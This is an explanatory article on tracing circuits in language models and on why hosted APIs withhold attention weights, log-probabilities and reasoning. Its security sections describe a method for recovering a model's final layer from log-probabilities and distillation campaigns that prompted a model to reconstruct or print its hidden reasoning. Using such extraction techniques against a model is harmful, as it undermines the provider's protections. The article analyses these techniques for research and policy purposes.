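# Tracing circuits during text generation when a model's API hides its attention patterns

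## Attention, token-by-token generation and circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is a family of methods that explain why a language model produced a particular output. A researcher starts from the output and traces the computation back through the model's internal components to the words of the prompt. Many of the paths traced this way pass through attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. Each time the model processes a word, attention computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that word and the ones before it. These weights determine which words the information comes from.

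People who run a model on their own computers can save its attention patterns. But most of the strongest models are available only through a hosted API, an interface to a model that runs on someone else's machines. Hosted APIs return text and sometimes a few probabilities, but not attention patterns. Working through one attention calculation by hand helps show what is missing.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

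A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

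Each part reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because it is a sum, researchers can split the model's final prediction into contributions from individual components, and circuit tracing relies heavily on this.

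The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. To show what heads are for, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so it can continue "Barack" with "Obama" but can't make predictions that depend on an earlier word.

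### One head, three tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the calculation inside a head as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For every token, the head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into tables, one row per token. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. d is the number of entries in a key. Without the division by √d, this kind of attention performs worse than an older alternative when keys are long. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to one. Text-generating models also apply a causal mask, which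 blocks attention to later tokens.

In this example, the head is processing "her" in the text "Anna lost her", where each word is one token. The dimension d is 4, and the query for "her" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The numbers are invented, and the value vectors have only two entries to keep the sums short.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
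| Anna | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| her | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results: 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 2), which comes to about (7.1, 1.4). A fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, converts this result to the length of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at "her". That position now carries information that came mostly from "Anna", so researchers say that the head attends to "Anna".

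A large attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution. Here "her" has more than twice the weight of "lost" but adds a smaller vector to the sum, because its value vector is small. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, make the same point about methods that rely on attention weights alone.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

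If the query for "her" changes to (0, 0, 0, 2) and everything else stays the same, the dot products become 0, 4 and 2, the weights become 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and the output becomes (1.4, 7.1). The head now attends most to "lost" instead of "Anna".

If we keep the original query and swap the values of "Anna" and "lost" instead, the weights stay as they were in the table, with most of the attention on "Anna", yet the output is again (1.4, 7.1). Someone who sees only the head's output cannot tell which of the two mechanisms produced it, but the attention pattern shows which one did.

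Elhage and colleagues call the two halves of the calculation the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit combines the query and key matrices and determines where a head attends. The OV circuit combines the output and value matrices and determines what information the head moves from there. Researchers can therefore study one while holding the other fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice, once to record every attention pattern and once with those patterns frozen. In the small attention-only model they study, freezing the patterns makes the output a linear function of the input tokens, which is much easier to analyse.

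The split between a head's two circuits also explains some errors that would look baffling from outside the model. A head in a one-layer model that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its two circuits cannot represent the three-way combination.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined both the QK and OV sides of heads that perform a recognisable job in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John on a trip to a shop, and break off after "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". On the QK side, some heads in the later layers, which they called name movers, gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test the OV side, the researchers simulated perfect attention to a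 name and checked whether the head's output placed that name among the five top-scoring tokens. For name movers it did so in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Generation has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it produces new tokens one at a time. Because each new token depends on the one before it, the decode steps of a single request cannot run in parallel (*Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, 2025).

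Prefill gives every head a triangular table of weights. If the query for "lost" in the example is (0, 2, 0, 0), its dot products with the first two keys are equal, and the head's full pattern is:

| Token being processed | Weight on "Anna" | Weight on "lost" | Weight on "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | | |
| lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| her | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

Prefill also yields the first output token, as *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) points out. Suppose it is "keys". The first decode step processes "keys", adds a fourth row with four weights, and predicts the next token. So the row for "her", one position earlier, bears most directly on why the model wrote "keys". This offset is easy to miss when matching attention patterns to generated text.

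Attention tables grow quadratically with prompt length, since a prompt of n tokens gives each head n(n+1)/2 weights. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is 500,500 weights per head, or about 72 million across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The first decode step adds another 144,144 across all heads.

Each decode step needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Serving software stores them in the KV cache because recomputing them every time would be wasteful. The cached keys and values stay valid because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the representations of earlier ones, as Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* explains. At each step, the software computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with every stored key.

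The cache does not contain attention weights, because a head uses each row of weights only once, to mix the values, and the next token needs a new row. Some software, such as *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), never writes the full table of attention weights to the GPU's main memory.

The cached keys and values take up a lot of memory. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the cache's size in bytes as 2 × L × ℓ × D × (h_kv/h) × b, where L is the number of layers, ℓ the number of tokens, D the length of the residual stream, h the number of heads, h_kv the number of separate key-value sets that the heads share, and b the bytes per number. The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. At two bytes per number, GPT-2 small needs about 37 kilobytes per token, and Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, needs about 500.

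### From the last layer to a chosen token

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the newest position by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the natural logarithm of a probability is called a log-probability. The software then samples a token at random according to the probabilities, or in the simplest setting takes the most probable one, and appends it to the text.

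Suppose the vocabulary held only "keys", "way" and "phone", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the log-probabilities −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between log-probabilities match the gaps between logits. An outside user can therefore compute the logit difference between two candidate tokens, a standard measure in circuit research, if the API returns log-probabilities for both. Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name on their task. A gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

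### Circuits and the tests for them

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. For the "Mary and John" task, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to change the queries of the name mover heads, which turns their attention away from "John". The name movers then copy the other name, "Mary".

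Ablation means removing part of an input or of a model to measure what changes. To ablate a model component, researchers replace its output with zeros or with its average output over many texts. Wang and colleagues preferred averages because zeros gave noisy results. A small effect does not prove that the component had no role, since in their experiments backup heads began copying the name once the usual name-mover heads were ablated.

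Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its internal values, and inserting some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts share the same language and grammar, so if the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the inserted values carry information about the landmark.

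An attribution graph maps the computation behind one output token on one prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and internal features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Its weighted edges show how much each node contributed to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs by replacing the MLPs with a more interpretable component and freezing the attention patterns at the values the original model computed.

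Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap with QK attributions, which break an attention score into interactions between features.

These methods have not fully explained any large model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has shifted somewhat from trying to understand mechanisms fully towards work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes internal evidence more valuable.

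### Four levels of access

How much of this a researcher can do depends on what the interface exposes.

| Access | What the user gets | What the user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The generated text | Whether a change to the prompt changes the output |
| Text with log-probabilities | Also log-probabilities, usually for the likeliest tokens | How far a change to the prompt shifts a token's probability, even if the text stays the same |
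| Readable internals | Also internal values, such as attention patterns and the residual stream | Where heads attend and which components are active |
| Readable and changeable internals | Also the ability to overwrite internal values and continue the run | Whether a component causes the behaviour |

Published schemes divide access differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use three levels. Black-box access covers queries and outputs, grey-box access includes both log-probabilities and some neuron activations, and white-box access includes viewing and changing internal states. The grey-box level is too broad for circuit work, since a log-probability describes only the end of the computation. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use finer levels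 for detecting lies in language models, moving from reply text to word probabilities and then to hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Reading that first hidden layer made the crucial difference in their tests, so some audits can manage with far less than a full view of the model.

To trace circuits, a researcher must be able to read and change a model's internals. Ameisen and colleagues compute an attribution graph by reading the model's activations and attention patterns and running a backward pass, which calculates how a small change at one point would affect another. The graph is a hypothesis, because the components they substitute for the model's MLPs may work differently from the originals. Even the largest set they built for an 18-layer test model matched that model's top prediction on only half of a varied set of prompts. They therefore test each graph by altering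 features and checking that the rest of the model responds as predicted. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents the open-source package circuit-tracer, which also computes a graph and then intervenes on its features.

A researcher who could only read a model's internals could propose a circuit but could not test it this way. Outside evaluators seldom have even read access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the most advanced systems as often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion.

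## What hosted APIs return, and the security reasons for returning little

A hosted API returns the model's reply, a count of the tokens used and, for many recent models, an encrypted copy of the reasoning. As of late 2026, the main APIs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not return attention patterns. They also return less for the newest models than for some older ones, because the companies have cut back log-probabilities and hide the model's reasoning.

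### Current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Most of the strongest models now write out intermediate steps, called reasoning or thinking, before they answer. These steps are tokens, like the rest of the output. Developers can often choose how much reasoning a model does.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, they can request log-probabilities only when the reasoning setting is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The September 2026 entry for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of log-probabilities among the changes developers should consider before switching to it. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 models.

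A researcher can therefore get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Sol by turning its reasoning off. But these values come from a different computation than the one the model performs when it reasons first, because there are then no reasoning tokens to attend to.

The sample responses in *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation page on reasoning in its Claude models, contain thinking blocks and text blocks but no log-probabilities. Users of Claude Fable 5.2 cannot turn reasoning off, change the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), or write the first words of the model's answer. Google likewise tells developers who move to its Gemini 4 models to remove temperature settings and pre-written openings from their requests.

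Writing the opening of the model's reply in advance is useful for circuit work. The "Mary and John" experiments, for example, depended on stopping the text right before the name. If an API does not let users write the opening, they have to ask for the sentence in some other way and hope that the model reaches the same point.

### The withdrawal of log-probabilities

Google was still promoting log-probabilities in 2025. An engineer at the company, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them that July as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Users could get log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives at each step. In Dong's example, the model has to classify the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral:

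| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 0.979 |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.008 |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.004 |

The gap between the first two is 4.80, so "Neutral" is about 120 times as likely as "Positive". If deleting "really" shrank the gap to 3, the model would still nearly always answer "Neutral". The log-probabilities would show the change, but a user who saw only the text would probably conclude that the word had no effect.

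Log-probabilities describe only the end of the model's computation, so Dong's further claim that the model's reasoning was no longer a black box is overstated.

Without log-probabilities, a user has to estimate them by sending the same request many times and counting the answers. At a probability of 0.008, "Positive" would turn up about once in 124 attempts. Some tokens might never turn up. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, fixes a setting called top-p at 0.99, which limits sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99. In Dong's example, the three listed tokens reach that total, so no other token could appear under the same setting.

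Google's users learned of the withdrawal of log-probabilities piecemeal, and much of the evidence comes from posts on the company's developer forum. Access had been limited before. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread that mentions Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models, one developer quoted an error message about a daily limit on requests with log-probabilities, which appeared after three calls. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had started failing that day. One said that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning log-probabilities too.

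That last change was apparently temporary or did not affect everyone. In July or August 2026, another developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision and was told that the feature was working as intended and that 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities. In a separate thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer moving to Google's newer Interactions API could not find any fields for requesting log-probabilities.

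Google is also phasing out the older Gemini models. In September 2026, it restricted the 2.5 models in the Gemini API to people who were already using them (Google, 2026). According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements, requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash have gone to 3.x models since 1 December. If the forum reply is right, those requests no longer return log-probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available.

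| Model | Can users get log-probabilities? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.x | No, according to the forum reply |
| Gemini 4 | Unclear: Google's migration guide does not mention them |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None in Anthropic's sample responses |

OpenAI's guide gives no reason for its rule, and neither does the reply on Google's forum.

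### Hidden reasoning and unknown token positions

Hidden reasoning causes a different problem for circuit tracing. An attention pattern is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens its weights refer to.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of its reasoning shows it dividing repeatedly to get 21: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. When the model writes "21" in its reply, an attention head could copy it from the end of the reasoning. A user who sees only the question and the reply might look for a circuit that computes 21 directly from 1071 and 462.

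Suppose the question takes 20 tokens, the hidden reasoning 100 and the reply so far 10. Each head's next row of attention then has 130 weights, but the user knows the tokens at only 30 of those positions. Even if the API returned the whole row, the user would not know which tokens the other 100 weights referred to.

On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic leaves the visible reasoning field empty by default. Users can ask for a summary, but no setting returns the original text. A different model writes the summary, so its words do not line up with the positions that Claude attended to. The API may also refuse requests meant to make Claude repeat its reasoning in the reply. Since Anthropic charges for all the reasoning tokens, users can roughly estimate their number from the bill.

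The number of unknown positions grows as a conversation gets longer. Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in its context by default, so later tokens can attend to it. Anthropic's software also writes the thinking and effort settings into the prompt, so some of the prompt's tokens do not come from the user.

OpenAI and Google have similar arrangements. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6, describe encrypted reasoning items, and GPT-5.6 also reuses reasoning from earlier turns by default. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* introduced a requirement that developers send back "thought signatures", encrypted representations of the model's internal reasoning. Google's Japanese-language documentation, *Gemini が考えています*, lists a signature as a required part of every reasoning step, while the readable summary is optional and can be empty.

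Some experiments may still be possible when the reasoning is encrypted, because a user can send it back without being able to read it. For example, a researcher might change a number in the original question, keep the encrypted reasoning the same, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the model must have used the question directly as well as its earlier reasoning. This would be a crude version of freezing one part of a model while changing another.

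Anthropic now blocks that experiment on its newest models. According to its help article *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the reasoning and continue. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2, but on some slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

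### Recovering part of a model from its log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can reveal some of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent less than $20 to recover the last matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which produces the logits. They also learned that the models' residual streams had 1,024 and 2,048 entries, respectively.

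For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width of the residual stream, for under $200. They estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI approved the extraction of the last-layer weights beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

The method works because a model computes many logits from far fewer internal values. GPT-4, for example, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the residual stream of a large model has thousands of entries. Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream with a single entry, x, and its last matrix is (2, 1, 0). Its logits are always (2x, x, 0). Someone who saw the logits for several prompts would notice that each set was a multiple of the others, and could conclude that the model computed them all from a single number. The same reasoning gives the number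 of entries in a real model's residual stream.

The logits do not fully determine the matrix. The matrix (2, 1, 0) with x = 1 gives the logits (2, 1, 0), and so does the matrix (4, 2, 0) with x = 0.5. In a model whose residual stream has thousands of entries, those entries can be mixed together reversibly and the matrix adjusted to compensate, without changing the output on any prompt. This is why Carlini and colleagues could recover the matrix only up to a linear transformation. For a residual stream of 1,024 entries, that leaves about a million numbers undetermined.

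To check the method, they tried it on six open models whose true dimensions they knew. For five, the estimate was off by at most one. For GPT-2 small, they got 757 instead of 768 because, they found, the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive, a documented case of a security problem leading to restrictions on what an API provides. But the attack was much narrower than circuit tracing. The last matrix comes after all the attention layers, so recovering it does not show where any head attends. Carlini and colleagues also list attention among the components that earlier methods for extracting whole networks could not handle.

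The attack doesn't explain the more recent withdrawal of log-probabilities very well either. Google promoted the feature the year after the paper came out, and OpenAI still allows log-probabilities on GPT-6 Sol when reasoning is off. Both companies may have had other reasons. For example, log-probabilities could help someone train a copy of a model, because they show how likely the other tokens were as well as which one the model chose.

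### Distillation as the stated reason for hiding reasoning

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can use it to copy abilities without permission. Anthropic says it encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent such copying. It introduced the newer checks because users could edit earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning.

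The company had described the scale of the problem in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
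| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

These figures come from Anthropic, which says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. But Anthropic also used the report to argue for controls on chip exports, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

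The campaigns help explain why Anthropic hides reasoning in particular. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produced training data even though the original reasoning was hidden. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

These campaigns are a much weaker reason to hide attention patterns. All three companies used ordinary replies to ordinary requests and didn't need the model's internal values, so an API that returns only text doesn't prevent this kind of copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

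Access to internal values might still make copying faster or cheaper. The campaigns don't show whether it would, because none of the companies had that access.

### What attention weights would reveal

Anthropic does not mention attention weights when it explains why it encrypts reasoning. Applying its argument to them is an inference, though the mathematics of attention gives some idea of what an outsider could learn from them.

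In the "Anna lost her" example, the head gave "Anna" a weight of 0.665 and "lost" a weight of 0.090. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 2, which is the difference between their scores before softmax. Attention weights therefore reveal differences between scores, just as log-probabilities reveal differences between logits. Since the scores are dot products, an outsider with enough precise weights could work out the dimension of the queries and keys and recover them up to a linear transformation, for much the same reason that Carlini and colleagues could recover the last matrix.

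Attention patterns would expose parts of every layer that the model's text does not. This might not help a competitor much, because a working copy would also need the heads' OV circuits and the MLPs.

Attention patterns could also reveal something about private text, such as the instructions that companies building products on hosted models often add and their customers cannot see. The number of weights in a complete row would show how long the hidden text was, and large weights would show which parts of it the model was using at that moment, though they would not directly show the words. An API could avoid most of this by returning weights only for tokens the user can already see, but the user could not then tell which hidden tokens received the rest of the attention.

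None of these concerns about copying applies to models whose weights are already public. Google offers its open-weight Gemma 4 models through the same API as Gemini, and its page *Ejecuta Gemma con la API de Gemini* presents this as a convenient alternative to running Gemma locally. The sample code there prints only the text of the reply. A researcher who wants Gemma's attention patterns can download the model and compute them, so Google would gain no secrecy by withholding them. Efficiency is a more plausible reason here, because the software that serves models to many users at once is built to avoid storing attention weights.

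## Why serving software does not keep attention weights

Developers of serving software try to generate as many tokens per second as possible on each GPU. Writing all the attention weights to memory and reading them back can take longer than the arithmetic, so fast attention software avoids storing the complete set.

### FlashAttention, one block at a time

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. The A100, a common data-centre GPU, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which transfers up to 2 terabytes per second. Its on-chip memory holds 192 kilobytes for each of its 108 processors and transfers about 19 terabytes per second in total.

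A simple implementation of attention writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to mix the values. Dao and colleagues designed FlashAttention to avoid these transfers. It loads the keys and values in blocks that fit in on-chip memory and does all the work on each block there.

Each softmax weight depends on a total over all the tokens, but FlashAttention can still process them one block at a time. It keeps three running results for each query: the largest score, the sum of the exponentials, and the weighted sum of the values. It subtracts the largest score so far from each score before taking the exponential, because the exponential of a large score can be too big for the hardware to represent. If a later block contains a larger score, the software scales down both sums to match.

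The second query from the "Anna lost her" example gave scores of 0, 2 and 1 after the division by √4. In this illustration, each block holds one token, although real blocks hold many.

| Block | Score | Largest so far | Old results multiplied by | Running sum | Running output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | | 1 | (10, 0) |
| lost | 2 | 2 | e⁻² = 0.135 | 0.135 + 1 = 1.135 | (1.35, 0) + (0, 10) = (1.35, 10) |
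| her | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.135 + 0.368 = 1.503 | (1.35, 10) + 0.368 × (2, 2) = (2.09, 10.74) |

Dividing the last output by the last sum gives (1.4, 7.1), the same answer as before. FlashAttention computes attention exactly.

After the first block, "Anna" has a provisional weight of 1, because no other token has appeared yet. After the second, its weight is 0.135/1.135, or 0.119. Its final weight, 0.090, is known only after the third block. By then the software has already mixed Anna's value into the output and discarded the score. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) points out that FlashAttention computes the product of the weights and the values but never has the final weights.

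The software can keep one number per query, the largest score plus the logarithm of the sum. Here that is 2 + ln 1.503, or 2.41. A token's weight is e raised to its score minus this number, so for "Anna" it is e^(0 − 2.41) = 0.090. Anyone who has this number, the query and the keys can recover any of the query's weights by repeating the dot product.

Dao and colleagues use this trick in training, which needs the weights a second time, because recomputing them is faster than storing them. On GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention did about 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved 4.4 gigabytes through main memory instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Those timings include the backward pass used in training, so the gain in serving will differ.

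### How much space the weights would take

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. At two bytes per weight and 16,384 tokens, the sizes are:

| What to store | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from one decode step | 1,024 × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 34 MB |
| Full tables for the prompt | 1,024 × 16,384² × 2 bytes | 550 GB |
| The same, without the empty half above the diagonal | Half of the above | 275 GB |
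| KV cache for the prompt | 2 × 32 × 16,384 × 4,096 × (8/32) × 2 bytes | 2.1 GB |

The full tables would take up 550 gigabytes, enough to fill almost seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The software could compute one layer at a time and move the weights off the GPU, but the transfer would become the bottleneck. It would take about nine seconds at 60 gigabytes per second, which is roughly the limit of the connection between a current data-centre GPU and the rest of the computer.

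Each decode step is easier to handle on its own, but a 2,000-token reply to the same prompt would produce another 71 gigabytes of attention weights. At 50 tokens per second, the provider would have to send that one user about 1.7 gigabytes per second, alongside a few hundred bytes of text.

These sizes shrink quickly with shorter prompts. For a 17-token prompt, about the length of the "Mary and John" sentences, the full tables of Llama-3.1-8B would take less than 0.6 megabytes.

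The last row of each table shows only where each head attended just before the model wrote the token in question. The "Mary and John" circuit also depends on heads that detect the repeated name at the second "John", several tokens earlier, so tracing it requires the rows for earlier positions too.

### Shared batches and recorded instructions

Serving software also makes it awkward to add code that inspects a model while it runs. One reason is continuous batching, in which the software assembles a new batch of tokens from the waiting requests before each pass through the model. One pass might process 500 tokens of one user's prompt and a single new token for each of 40 other users, all stacked in one table. By the next pass, some of those replies may have ended and new requests may have taken their place. Inspection code therefore has to work out at every pass which rows belong to the request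 it is examining.

CUDA graphs cause a different difficulty. A pass through a model consists of many small GPU programs, called kernels. Normally the computer's main processor starts them individually, which wastes time. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence so that the GPU can replay it without waiting for the main processor. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) studies how vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, starts up. It reports that vLLM records a dummy pass at start-up, that it has to make a separate recording for each batch size, and that the total time grows with the number of recordings.

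A replay repeats the recorded kernels with the same table shapes and memory addresses. Ordinary Python code inserted into the model does not run during a replay, so a researcher who relies on it must turn the graphs off. Alternatively, the researcher can write the inspection code as GPU kernels and include it in the recording. The code then needs a fixed-size buffer, even though a row of attention weights gets longer with every token. The buffer also takes memory from the KV cache, which limits how many users the GPU can serve at once.

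Changing the recording requires restarting the service. Blum and colleagues measured restart times of 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B, and the recording took about 70% of that time. During a restart, the service cannot respond to requests, and requests in progress lose their KV caches.

### What vLLM and Transformers return

vLLM has no built-in option to return attention weights. Its attention layer stores the keys and values, performs attention and returns only the output, according to vLLM's code documentation. By default it uses FlashAttention on some generations of Nvidia GPU and FlashInfer, a similar set of kernels, on the newer Blackwell generation, as vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support* shows. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, confirmed in November 2026 that vLLM does not support access to attention. They wrote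 a plug-in that adds it by saving queries and keys and rebuilding the weights of selected heads.

vLLM can return the residual stream, which its developers call hidden states. An older and apparently automated reply on the project's forum, *Customized Model Generation Verification*, gave performance and architecture as reasons for not offering even that. The developers added the option in version 0.18.0 because people who train small "draft" models to speed up generation need the data. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that most deployments don't need hidden states, so the feature could not be allowed to slow down normal serving. It saves them only for the tokens of the prompt.

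The developers added the feature with little extra work by storing the hidden states in a spare KV cache, since vLLM could already manage that memory. This works because every token has a hidden state of the same size. Attention weights would be harder to store this way because the row for token 10 has 10 weights per head, while the row for token 10,000 has 10,000. Even hidden states take up a lot of space. For four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model at about 8,000 tokens, they come to 268 megabytes, which Schmitt-Ulms considers impractical to put in the body of an API response, so vLLM writes them to a file.

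Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open-weight models, can return attention weights but does not by default. If a user sets `output_attentions=True`, it returns one table per layer with every head's weights after softmax (Hugging Face, *Model outputs*).

It also depends on how the library computes attention. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several fast implementations, including FlashAttention and one built into PyTorch, the software underneath. The PyTorch version does not support the option. It logs a warning and returns no weights, so a user may get a list with an empty entry for every layer. The remedy is to select the slower "eager" implementation, which computes the full table. (Serving engineers also use "eager" for running a model without CUDA graphs, which is a separate setting.)

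### Keeping only the large weights

Blum and colleagues at the Technion built OrigaMI in July 2026 to run interpretability tools inside a serving system. It extends vLLM and includes FlashInspect, a modified FlashAttention that saves attention weights above a chosen threshold, τ.

FlashInspect has to select which weights to save before it has computed their final values. A provisional weight can only fall as more blocks are processed, so FlashInspect discards a token's weight if it is already below the threshold τ when the token's block is processed. Otherwise, it keeps the token's score as a candidate. At the end, a second kernel computes the final weights and removes any that have fallen below τ.

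With τ = 0.1 in the example above, all three tokens become candidates, with provisional weights of 1, 0.881 and 0.245. Their final weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, so the second kernel drops "Anna", whose weight of 0.090 is below τ.

The weights in a row add up to one, so at most 1/τ weights can reach τ. If τ is 0.01, the software saves at most 100 weights per head for each query, however long the text is. At 16,384 tokens, one decode step of Llama-3.1-8B would then produce at most 102,400 saved weights instead of 16.8 million. The list of candidates can be longer, so Blum and colleagues reserve 16 times as much room for it. If the list still overflows, the software marks the output as incomplete, which never happened in their experiments.

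They tested FlashInspect on Llama-3.1-8B with inputs of 16,000 tokens and outputs of 2,000, and compared it with ordinary FlashAttention followed by a second computation of the scores:

| Method | Increase in time between tokens | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInspect | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Recomputing the scores | 22.7% | 19.9% |

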